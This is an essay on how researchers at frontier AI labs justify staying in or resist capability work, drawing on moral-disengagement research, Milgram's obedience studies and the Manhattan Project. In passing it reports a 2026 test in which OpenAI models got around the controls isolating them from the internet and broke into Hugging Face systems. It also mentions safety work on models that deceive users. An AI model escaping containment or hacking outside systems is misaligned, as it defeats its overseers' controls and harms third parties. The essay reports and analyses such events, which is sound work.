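# How researchers inside frontier AI labs justify or resist work on more capable AI

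## What is the conflict, and how can we tell whether an objection changed anything?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many researchers and executives at these companies say the systems they are working towards could kill everyone, and most of them carry on with the work. A few resign, and others sign letters or argue inside the company for slower or more careful development. The scientists who built the atomic bomb during the Second World War faced a similar problem and left a large record of what they tried.

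A case from September 2026 shows the conflict. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger did not resign, and three days later Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* described him as still working at Anthropic.

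His estimate is not unusual in the field. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI advances causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". These numbers don't all measure the same thing (Amodei's outcome is vaguer than extinction, and only some of the estimates have a time limit), and all of them are personal judgments. But the conflict is between what a person believes about the work and the fact that they do it, so it doesn't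 depend on the numbers being right.

There would be no conflict if the warnings were insincere. VandeHei and Allen report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours the leading companies. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, so they did have a financial motive. But Hubinger had expressed his worries inside Anthropic a year earlier. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he published as evhub (2025), is a version of a document he had written for colleagues there about a month before. In it he said that most current models were pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. An internal document from autumn 2025 is unlikely to have been written to impress investors in autumn 2026. Marketing is therefore a weak explanation for Hubinger's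 warnings, though this doesn't show that every executive who talks about extinction is sincere.

The computer scientist Cal Newport gives the outsider's reaction in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He writes that employees of an American company say they are building something that may cause mass death, and then declare that they have no interest in stopping. The posts he quotes contain no such declaration. Newport infers it from their authors' decision to stay, and much of the dispute is about whether that inference is fair.

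### What the work is, and who decides

Capability work is research and engineering meant to make AI models more able, such as building larger models, improving training methods, or developing software agents that can work unsupervised for days. Safety work is meant to keep models under control and prevent harm from them, for example by testing whether a model deceives its users or building monitors that catch it when it does. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models. Hubinger does safety work, so unlike Coxon, he can answer Newport by saying that his own work is supposed to reduce the danger.

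The strength of that answer depends on how cleanly the two kinds of work can be separated, and they are hard to separate because some techniques serve both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Safety researchers did much to develop the method as a way of teaching machines what people want. It also turned raw language models into assistants that hundreds of millions of people would use, which brought in money for building stronger ones. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say there is no inherent conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They also accept that the consequences can be worse when such a model doesn't follow them. That concession matters because people who fear extinction are worried about rare failures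 rather than average behaviour.

Safety testing can itself be dangerous, because testing whether a model can hack requires letting it try. Hall describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

Strategic arguments also make it harder to separate safety work from capability work. In a reply to a critic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. If he is right, building a stronger model contributes to safety. This may be a good argument for running such a company, but it can't be used to sort jobs, because nearly all capability work at a careful lab would then count as safety work.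 It is more useful to classify work by what it is directly meant to do to the model, and to treat its wider effects as a separate question.

Newport objects to the category for a different reason. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of capability work, on agents that run for long periods with hacking tools and little supervision, and that the companies could drop it with essentially no effect on their projected revenue. He gives no figures for the revenue claim, but singling out one kind of work is still useful, because a researcher can object to it without objecting to all capability work.

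Senior executives, rather than the researchers who do the work, make at least three separate decisions about a model: whether to train it, whether to let staff use it internally, and whether to release it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a group of safety staff advises, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. A board seat can therefore matter more than a large number of signatures. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and who fears that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would permanently escape control, joined the company's board and its safety committee the day after Hubinger's post.

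Outsiders often learn of these decisions late. Nolan writes that OpenAI told reporters on 8 September 2026 that it had begun training on 28 August a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. By then, anyone outside the company who wanted to object was objecting to a training run that had started eleven days earlier.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong, and his terms are now standard. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within, whether through a quiet word with a manager or an open protest. Coxon used both, since he left and said why. Hubinger has used voice without exit, first in his internal document and then in public. An employee who is worried but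 stays and keeps quiet uses neither, and leaves almost no record.

Hirschman was interested in how the two responses interfere with each other. He started from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though competition from lorries for freight should have forced them to improve. He thought the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, and that they would have complained the most had they stayed. The railway could draw on public money, so losing their business did it little harm, and it no longer faced its most effective critics. The same could happen at an AI lab. If the most worried researchers leave and the company can easily replace them, the remaining staff will object less. But voice carries more weight when managers know the speaker might leave, so they can also easily disregard a workforce that would never resign.

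Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave an organisation and readier to speak up. He thought it could also trap them, and his example was American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government. When an organisation's harm falls on everybody, members can't escape it by leaving. They can then tell themselves that they must stay to prevent something worse, and this reason gets stronger as the organisation gets worse. They may be right, but the same reason would sound just as convincing to someone who was achieving nothing, so the only way to assess it is to look at what the people who stayed changed.

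### Levels of effect

An objection can have any of five effects on a project.

| Level | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Ignored | The objection never reached anyone with power over the project, or nobody with power responded |
| Heard | A decision-maker read or discussed it, and the work went on as before |
| Delayed the work | A test, training run or release came later than planned |
| Changed its terms | The work went ahead under different control, with different limits or for a different purpose |
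| Stopped it | The people in charge abandoned the project, or the part of it at issue |

The order is rough, since a two-year delay could matter more than a minor change of terms. The levels also apply to a particular project, not to the technology as a whole. If one lab cancels a model and a rival releases an equivalent a month later, the objectors stopped the first lab's model but not the capability.

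The scale doesn't measure publicity. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, by Axios's count, which shows strong public interest but doesn't yet show an effect on any training run. Hubinger's internal document probably counts as heard, since the colleagues he thanks for discussion and comments include Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. It was more a warning than an objection, because an objection is a request to do something differently.

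To rate an objection above "heard", we need a document or testimony showing that the decision-maker acted because of the objection, not merely after it. Minutes, orders, letters and diaries from the time are the best evidence. Later recollection is weaker, and the objectors' own belief that they made the difference is weaker still. Decision-makers also have reasons to misreport why they acted. An executive may credit staff concerns for a delay caused by a technical fault, because it makes the company look conscientious, and another may deny having given way to pressure.

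The summer of 2026 shows why the standard is needed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, and Nolan writes that they did so partly in response to the rising concern. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports a narrower step, saying that when the companies announced the break-ins, they said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. The break-ins alone could explain either pause. Nolan's "partly in response" is a reporter's wording rather than a statement from whoever gave the order, so on this reporting we can't credit the letter with the pause. We could if an executive had written that the signatures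 tipped the decision.

This standard will miss some real influence. A manager who drops a plan because she expects her team to revolt may never write down the reason. An objection that fails the test may therefore still have had an effect that nobody has shown. The problem is worse for AI labs than for the atomic bomb, because historians have had decades to study the government's wartime papers, while the labs' internal records are mostly closed.

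### The Manhattan Project in outline

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British participation. It originally aimed to get the bomb before Nazi Germany did. Gosling (2010), in the US Department of Energy's short history *The Manhattan Project*, traces the project to a letter that Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939 with the help of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States. Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and he believed that Germany was supporting the research. Germany made little progress towards a bomb during the war, but Allied fears lasted until an intelligence mission in 1944.

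Three sites matter most for the story of the objectors. Most of the organised objection arose at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago, which worked on the nuclear chain reaction and on plutonium. Oak Ridge in Tennessee produced enriched uranium and housed the pilot plant for plutonium. Los Alamos in New Mexico was the weapons laboratory, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to the Nuclear Museum, scientists there did most of the remaining research and built the bomb.

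The main dates up to early 1943 come from the American Institute of Physics, in AIP's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*:

- October 1939: Roosevelt sets up a committee on uranium.
- January 1942: the physicist Arthur Compton consolidates chain-reaction research at the new Met Lab.
- September 1942: Leslie Groves, an officer of the Army Corps of Engineers, takes charge of the project.
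- 2 December 1942: the Met Lab's experimental pile produces the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
- 16 July 1945: the project tests a bomb in the New Mexico desert, ten weeks after Germany's surrender.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: the United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Civilian scientists ran the early research, but the Army took over in 1942. A scientist with an objection was then expected to take it to the director of his laboratory, who could pass it to Groves. Groves answered to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and Stimson answered to the president, who was Roosevelt until his death in April 1945 and then Harry Truman. A few senior scientists could go around this chain because they advised Groves or knew people in Washington. But anyone in the chain could hold back a written protest, so we need to find out how far up it got and when.

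People often compare this project with AI labs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. The comparison usually rests on the scale of the possible harm, the mixture of civilian and military uses, and the origin of both technologies in scientific breakthroughs. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Michael Posner compares the people involved. He writes that the builders of both technologies raised alarms about their own work, and that the bomb's builders felt they lacked the power to impose limits. The wartime documents make it possible to check whether they did lack that power.

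AI development differs greatly from the Manhattan Project. The government paid for and controlled the bomb, whereas private industry is paying for AI, as *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) points out. Several rival companies are building AI at once, so persuading one decision-maker cannot settle whether it gets built. AI is also general-purpose software with many harmless uses, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is, while nobody at Los Alamos doubted that a bomb would kill people. Wartime secrecy kept the Manhattan Project's scientists from taking their case to the public, which AI researchers can now do quickly.

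## How do people keep doing work they believe is harmful?

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed the best-known psychological account of how people keep doing work that violates their own standards. He called the process moral disengagement. He used it to explain atrocities, and later applied it to executions, the arms trade and the tobacco industry. He meant it to cover ordinary, considerate people, so it could apply to a lab where nobody is callous.

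### How self-restraint works and how it fails

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, starts with how conscience normally restrains people. As they grow up, they adopt standards of right and wrong. They then watch what they do, compare it with those standards, and approve of themselves or condemn themselves. Bandura calls these reactions self-sanctions, and they mostly work in advance. A chemist who would despise herself for faking a safety test doesn't fake it, because she can foresee how she would feel.

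Self-sanctions only work when something activates them. Bandura calls it disengagement when a person fails to apply a standard to a particular act without giving up the standard itself. For example, a chemist who fakes results might still think that faking is wrong, but see what she is doing as tidying up noisy data or as her manager's decision.

Bandura lists eight mechanisms. The first three in the table change how a person sees the act, the next two hide the person's own part in it, the sixth concerns the act's effects, and the last two concern the victims.

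| Mechanism | What the person does | Example from technical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral justification | Presents the harmful act as serving a worthy purpose | An engineer builds software for tracking dissidents and thinks of it as protection against terrorism |
| Euphemistic labelling | Uses mild or technical words for the harm | People in the nuclear industry call an explosion an "energetic disassembly" |
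| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | A missile designer points out that older missiles killed more bystanders |
| Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as the decision of someone in authority | A programmer switches off a safety check on her manager's orders and regards the result as his problem |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Treats a shared act as nobody's in particular | An engineer who designed one valve in a missile doesn't think of himself as a weapons maker |
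| Distortion of consequences | Ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm | A tobacco company's scientist insists that nobody has proved that smoking causes cancer |
| Dehumanisation | Thinks of the victims as less than human | A drone engineer thinks of the people in the test footage as vermin |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims or the circumstances responsible | A car engineer blames dead drivers for trusting the steering software he wrote |

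Bandura considers the first three the most powerful set. Someone who sees harmful work as a moral duty feels self-approval instead of guilt and may work hard to become good at it, so conscientiousness doesn't protect against doing harmful work. He says the best functionaries feel a duty to their superiors but don't feel accountable for the effects of their work.

Organisations make some of this easier by dividing up the work. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, describes skilled people solving narrow problems, such as the tobacco industry chemists who discovered that ammonia speeds up the body's absorption of nicotine and the biotechnologists who engineered a tobacco plant with twice the usual nicotine. He also describes Frank Terpil, an American arms dealer who supplied torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. Terpil avoided finding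 out how his customers would use what he sold them ("I don't ever want to know that") and compared himself with the employees of Dow Chemical, who he was sure hadn't thought about the consequences of selling napalm.

People usually come to accept harmful work gradually. In Bandura's account, they begin with mildly harmful acts they can tolerate with some discomfort. The discomfort fades with repetition, and they go on to do things they would once have refused, sometimes without noticing that they have changed. A guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in 126 gas executions told an interviewer that he used to think about it after he got home, but that in the end "it was just another job".

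Bandura's theory fits AI work unevenly. Most of his cases involve people who harm identifiable victims. A researcher who fears extinction is adding to a risk, and the possible victims include her and her family, so she has little room to dehumanise or blame them. Distance matters much more, because Bandura points out that people find it easier to do harm when the suffering is out of sight and far in the future, and deaths that may never happen are even more remote. The mechanisms that hide responsibility also fit well, because large teams build a model and a few executives decide what to do with it.

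### What the experiments and surveys found

The most direct test of the theory dates from 1975, when Bandura, Underwood and Fromson asked participants to punish a group of problem-solvers with electric shocks when the group did badly. Participants chose the strength of the shock ten times, not knowing that nobody received any. The experimenters varied whether participants set the shock individually or jointly, and whether they had heard the problem-solvers described in humane, neutral or animal-like terms. As Bandura reports, participants punished more severely when they shared responsibility and when the description was dehumanising, and most severely when both were true. Those who were solely responsible for punishing people described in humane terms rarely made excuses for the punishment, and all of them disapproved of it.

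Because the experimenters set these conditions, the results are evidence that two of the eight mechanisms, diffused responsibility and dehumanisation, cause harsher treatment. The experimenters only recorded participants' excuses, so we can't tell whether making excuses led people to punish more harshly or punishing harshly led them to make excuses. The participants were also deciding about strangers in a laboratory, with no career or colleagues at stake, whereas an AI researcher may have had years to think about her choice.

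In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) compared three groups of staff at penitentiaries in three Southern US states: teams that carry out executions, teams that comfort the families of the victims and of the condemned, and guards who do neither. According to *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, Osofsky conducted 246 interviews, and staff filled in a questionnaire on how far they agreed with 19 statements, such as that murderers have lost the right to life because of the nature of their crimes. The execution teams scored highest on justifying executions, denying personal responsibility and dehumanising the prisoners. The support teams rejected such views, as did the uninvolved guards, though less strongly.

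*Moral Disengagement in State Executions* (Bandura, 2008) describes strap-down teams in which each member secures one part of the body, such as the left leg, or the right arm and torso. In the interviews, one man said, "It's not up to me to say yea or nay." Another was shaken by his first execution but not by the next few, and this disturbed him: "It affected me that it didn't affect me." However, people who already supported the death penalty were probably more willing to join execution teams, and that alone could produce much of the difference between the groups.

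Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, asked whether some people morally disengage more readily than others, and whether this predicts misconduct at work. They tested 74 statements about behavior such as lying, cheating and stealing on 454 employed adults. After a further study of 194 people, they narrowed these to a scale of eight, one for each mechanism of moral disengagement. They then compared people's scores with what those people did or said they would do.

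| Sample | Outcome | Correlation with the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 272 US undergraduates | How often they said they had cheated, lied or stolen, in a survey a month later | 0.31 |
| 304 MBA students | Whether, imagining themselves as a junior trader, they would send a client a fraudulent fax (18% would) | 0.23 |
| 250 US undergraduates | Whether, playing a manager, they would blame a subordinate to save their own bonus (11% did) | 0.23 |

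In the MBA study, each extra point on the seven-point scale roughly doubled the odds that a student would send the fax, after allowing for differences in moral reasoning. In a fifth study, of 141 employees in the southern US, the scale also predicted misconduct that supervisors and co-workers reported.

These effects are modest. A correlation of 0.31 means that the score accounts for about 10% of the variation in the misconduct people admitted to. Once Moore and colleagues controlled for empathy, manipulativeness, the importance people attach to being moral and the wish to look good, the score explained only a further 3%. The trait therefore matters across a workforce, but its effect is far too small to diagnose a particular employee. The outcomes were also acts that almost everybody considers wrong, such as defrauding a client, whereas building AI is legal, the companies do it openly, and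 well-informed people disagree about whether it is wrong.

The best recent synthesis of the workplace research is *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), which pools the results of earlier studies. It found that people who morally disengaged more also misbehaved more, helped their colleagues less and were more inclined to quit. As Bandura would predict, they were less likely to notice that a decision was an ethical one, and they expected to feel less guilt. But they reported more guilt and shame after misbehaving, so disengagement seems to work better at easing people's consciences before they act than afterwards.

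Bandura gives special weight to moral justification, but in Ogunfowora and colleagues' pooled results, euphemistic labelling had a stronger effect on misconduct than moral justification or diffusion of responsibility. They treat this as preliminary because few studies have measured the mechanisms separately. They also found that abusive supervision and office politics strongly encourage moral disengagement, while ethical leadership is a relatively weak deterrent. If the same is true of AI labs, a well-meaning chief executive will help less than one might hope.

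Research on AI developers themselves relies mostly on interviews. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* reports interviews with 40 of them about the ethics of their occupation. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) re-examines studies of this kind using "the problem of many hands", an idea from political philosophy that it is hard to hold any one person responsible for an outcome many people contributed to. This is close to what Bandura calls diffusion. The article argues that developers still see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, but they have no strong professional community to test their choices against, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their views.

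Griffin (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, adds other obstacles, including narrow technical roles, few occasions for reflection, and incentives that favour profit and prestige. Together, these findings suggest the workplace may matter at least as much as the developer's character. They are less useful for understanding people who think their work could kill everyone, a fear Griffin doesn't share. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says she "would go easy on the hype" and that no robot apocalypse is near.

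### Rival accounts

In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions clash, and that they reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. That is often the belief, since they can't undo what they have already done. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do dull tasks for an hour, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was enough reason to lie, while students who had lied for $1 needed to believe that what they said wasn't far from the truth.

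Dissonance theory has not replicated well. In 2024, 39 laboratories led by David Vaidis repeated a later version of the experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than those given no choice, but they didn't. Writing the essay did shift people's attitudes somewhat, but dissonance may not be the reason.

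In 2004, Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick described ethical fading, a process in which a person stops seeing the ethical side of a decision and believes she is making a purely technical or commercial choice. In an earlier experiment of theirs, participants played manufacturers who had agreed to cut pollution. Those who faced a small fine for breaking the agreement were less likely to keep it than those who faced no fine, and more likely to see the matter as a business decision. A weak penalty for breaking a lab's safety rules may likewise lead people to treat compliance as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Ethical fading overlaps somewhat with Bandura's concept of moral disengagement. Moore's *Moral Disengagement in Processes of Organizational Corruption* suggests that disengagement dampens people's awareness that a decision is an ethical one.

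The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, they judged the damage acceptable and used that judgement as the starting point for the next one. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed their procedures and believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly, so they had no guilt to suppress. Moore and colleagues use the lead-up to the same disaster to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, so the episode can fit more than one theory.

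Each of these accounts would show up differently at an AI lab. If dissonance is at work, researchers' estimates of the danger should fall the longer they stay. With ethical fading, staff discussing a release would rarely mention the people it might harm. With normalisation of deviance, they would tolerate a test failure that would have delayed a model a year earlier. On the public evidence, none of these three describes Hubinger well, since he has kept warning about the danger. Moral disengagement could still apply to him, because a person can describe a harm frankly and feel justified in contributing to it. But he may simply have a good reason for staying.

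### Objections to the theory

Much of the evidence consists of correlations between questionnaires. Someone who admits to lax attitudes on one form may just be more candid on the next, which would produce a correlation even if the attitudes had no effect on behaviour. Moore and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much people try to look good. This had essentially no relationship with the disengagement score in their first sample and a weak one in their second (a correlation of −0.16). Their reports from supervisors and co-workers also help, as does the 1975 experiment. *Moral disengagement in youth*, a review of 157 studies with 118,501 participants, found a significant association between disengagement and bad behaviour, but this helps less because correlations can't establish which came first, however many there are.

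People may act first, for money or out of habit, and think of a justification later. The month's gap between the two surveys of undergraduates doesn't rule this out, since students who cheated in the second month had probably cheated before the first. *Withstanding moral disengagement* describes a loop in which employees' earlier misconduct increases their moral disengagement, which leads to more misconduct. The loop breaks down among people who are confident that they can reflect on their conduct and regulate it. Bandura could accept all this, because in his account of gradual change, people grow more comfortable as they go, and a reason invented after the first act can still make the second one easier.

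The most serious problem is that the theory can label any defence of a disputed act as disengagement. The missile designer in the table may be right that his missile kills fewer bystanders, which would be a relevant point in its defence. As an example of advantageous comparison, Bandura cites the claim that American intervention in Vietnam saved people from Communist enslavement. Many historians would reject that claim, but showing that it is false requires arguments about Vietnam rather than psychology. The execution study has the same problem, because anyone who sincerely believes that murderers forfeit the right to life will agree with the statement to that effect and score as more disengaged.

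Bandura reports that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, and he attributes this to their hearing victims' families describe how brutally the murderers had killed their relatives. But the staff may instead have changed their minds because of what they learned about the crimes. The study's questionnaire can't distinguish such a change of mind from disengagement.

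Bandura can partly defend his label by saying that it describes what a reason does for the person who holds it, whether or not the reason is good. That is consistent, but the label then carries no criticism. A surgeon who cuts into a patient also has a moral justification that spares her from guilt, and nobody thinks she should feel guilty. Bandura does give grounds for suspicion of cost-benefit arguments for harmful acts. He calls them "quite slippery", because people are poor at predicting long-term consequences and judge the size of a threat subjectively. This applies both to a researcher who says that her work will prevent more harm than it causes and to a colleague who resigns because he expects the opposite, since both rely on forecasts.

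### Telling a rationalisation from a reason

A rationalisation is a justification that someone adopts because it permits what they already want to do. It may still be true, so whether the argument is sound and why the person adopted it are separate questions. To judge the motive, we need evidence from outside the argument, mainly about how the person handles it.

It is easier to tell whether someone is rationalizing if they said in advance what would change their mind. Suppose a researcher writes in January that she will leave if her company releases a model that has failed a particular safety test. In June the company does so, and she stays and offers a new reason. This is some evidence that she is rationalizing. The evidence would be weaker if she explained why the January condition had been a mistake, and stronger if every revision she had ever made favored staying. A condition such as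 "if things get really bad" is too vague to be useful, because she can always say that they haven't. The Manhattan Project is an unusually clear case because many of its scientists said they joined for fear of a German bomb, and that danger disappeared before they had finished.

Another sign is whether people still accept the reason once the incentive is gone. At an AI lab the incentive may be shares in the company, but it may equally be interesting problems, status or friendships. Asking a researcher whether she would do the same work on an academic salary is of little use, because she can say yes without giving anything up. Better evidence comes from people who have lost the incentive, such as former employees who have sold their shares, and from informed outsiders who never had it. An argument that persuades almost nobody except shareholders is suspect. Former employees are not neutral,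 though. Some left because they already rejected the argument, and people who gave up a good job have a motive to believe they were right to leave.

We can also ask whether the reason affects how the person does the job. Someone who stays in order to make a project safer should be doing things that an indifferent colleague in the same post wouldn't, such as pressing for a test that delays a release, or risking her standing with a manager by raising an unpopular objection. If she fails, that doesn't show she was insincere. But if she would work exactly the same way without that reason, it probably isn't what keeps her there.

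Terpil's interviews suggest two more checks. The first is whether someone wants to know if the factual claim she relies on is false. Terpil took care not to learn what his customers did with his equipment. A researcher who stays because she thinks her lab is more careful than its rivals should be curious about evidence that it isn't. The second check is whether she would accept her own argument from a stranger, since Terpil also excused himself by pointing to other people in the same position. A tobacco chemist could say that a competitor would have discovered the effect of ammonia anyway. An AI researcher who finds this argument weak, but makes it about her own work, needs to explain what makes her case different. There may well be a difference, and we will usually learn more from her explanation than from her original argument.

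Visible distress is a poor guide to whether a researcher can be trusted. Ogunfowora and colleagues found that people who had disengaged more felt more guilt and shame after misconduct. A calm colleague may have worked through the question years ago and reached an answer she can defend.

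## What makes some people refuse?

A person can recognize her own excuses and still carry on with the work, because stopping often means defying a manager in front of colleagues. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied defiance of authority in experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. The experiments are old and disputed, but they remain useful because he tested the choice to obey or refuse under many different conditions.

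*The Perils of Obedience* describes the standard version of Milgram's experiment. A volunteer played the "teacher" and had to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks rose in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who felt nothing, but the volunteer heard him grunt at 75 volts, demand his release at 150 and scream at 285. Whenever the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Of the 40 volunteers, 25 went all the way to 450 volts, though psychiatrists had predicted that only about one person in a thousand would.

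*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum shock. The rate depended heavily on the set-up.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
| --- | --- |
| The volunteer reads out the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 |
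| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| The volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves the room and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The learner is the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| The volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The absolute obedience rates are somewhat suspect. Many volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, as Lönnqvist (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, and the experimenter often pressed them harder than his script allowed. But researchers have also found high obedience since the 1960s. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a milder version that stopped at 150 volts and left out the learner's demand for release. They told participants at least three times that they could withdraw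 and keep their payment, and 36 of 40 still pressed every switch.

Work at an AI lab most resembles the version of Milgram's obedience experiment in which someone else gives the shocks. Most researchers improve one part of a model and never decide whether to release it. In that version, Milgram's volunteers said that the person giving the shocks was responsible. Bandura calls this displacement of responsibility.

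Milgram also saw many people protest without refusing. One man, whom he called Fred Prozi, objected repeatedly that the learner might be dying. Prozi asked who would take responsibility, and when the experimenter said he would, Prozi went on to 450 volts. People who protested but obeyed often felt afterwards that they had been "on the side of the angels". An employee who criticises a model at every meeting and then helps release it may feel the same.

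### Allies

In the version with two rebellious teachers, both played by actors, 36 of the 40 volunteers joined them in refusing. When the actors urged obedience instead, the result was close to that of the standard version. This suggests that many volunteers already wanted to stop and found it easier after seeing someone else do it, rather than simply copying their peers.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) found a similar effect with no authority giving orders. He asked groups of students which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were working for him, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants, who would normally have made mistakes less than 1% of the time, went along with the group in 36.8% of their answers. When one other person answered truthfully, the participants made only a quarter as many errors.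 Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter was more wrong than the majority, so a dissenter helped participants answer correctly without having to agree with them.

Asch then took the ally away. When the partner joined the majority after six rounds, participants' errors rose to about the level of people who never had a partner. When he left the room for an appointment instead, errors rose less. By analogy, a worried researcher who publicly changes her mind may discourage her colleagues more than one who resigns. That would make Hirschman's concern about exit slightly less serious, though Asch's partner left for an innocent reason and the effect had to last only a few minutes.

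In Asch's conformity experiments, participants compared the lengths of lines, and the right answer was easy to see. But experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a researcher who moves towards her colleagues' view may be learning from them rather than giving in to pressure.

### Objecting early

The sociologist Matthew Hollander listened to recordings of more than 100 of Milgram's sessions and found six ways of resisting, from silence and nervous laughter to saying outright "I can't do this anymore" (Barncard, 2015, *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'*). Obedient and disobedient volunteers used all six, but those who eventually refused started earlier and used more of them. According to The Psychologist, Hollander found that 98% of those who refused tried outright to stop at least once, which is close to true by definition. More interestingly, 19% of those who finished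 also did so and then gave way.

Rochat and Blass (2014), in *Milgram's Unpublished Obedience Variation and its Historical Relevance*, found the same pattern when volunteers brought a friend. Those who questioned the procedure before giving more than ten shocks succeeded in defying the experimenter. Neither study shows that objecting early causes people to refuse later, because the most troubled volunteers probably objected sooner and would have been more likely to stop anyway.

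*Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) combined eight versions of the experiment and found that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Refusal was not associated with his growing pain. Packer concludes that those who refused thought the learner's right to leave overrode the experimenter's orders. AI development rarely offers such a clear moment to refuse, because each model is somewhat more capable than the last and there is no one in the learner's position asking to be released.

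### Believing in the purpose

Milgram thought that his obedient volunteers had come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* that they were instead "engaged followers" who believed in the science and thought they were helping it. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who pooled the data.) Volunteers tended to continue if the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused if he said they had no other choice. After Milgram had explained the deception and praised their contribution, one volunteer told him, "I am happy to have been of service".

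If Haslam and Reicher are right, staff who believe in an AI company's mission will be harder to stop than staff who are there for the money. They will put imagination and effort into the work without needing orders. A manager who wants a risky model released sooner will probably get further by saying the mission depends on it than by insisting. This is a particular problem for companies whose stated mission is to make AI safe, since that mission can attract the people most worried about AI and give them a reason to help build it.

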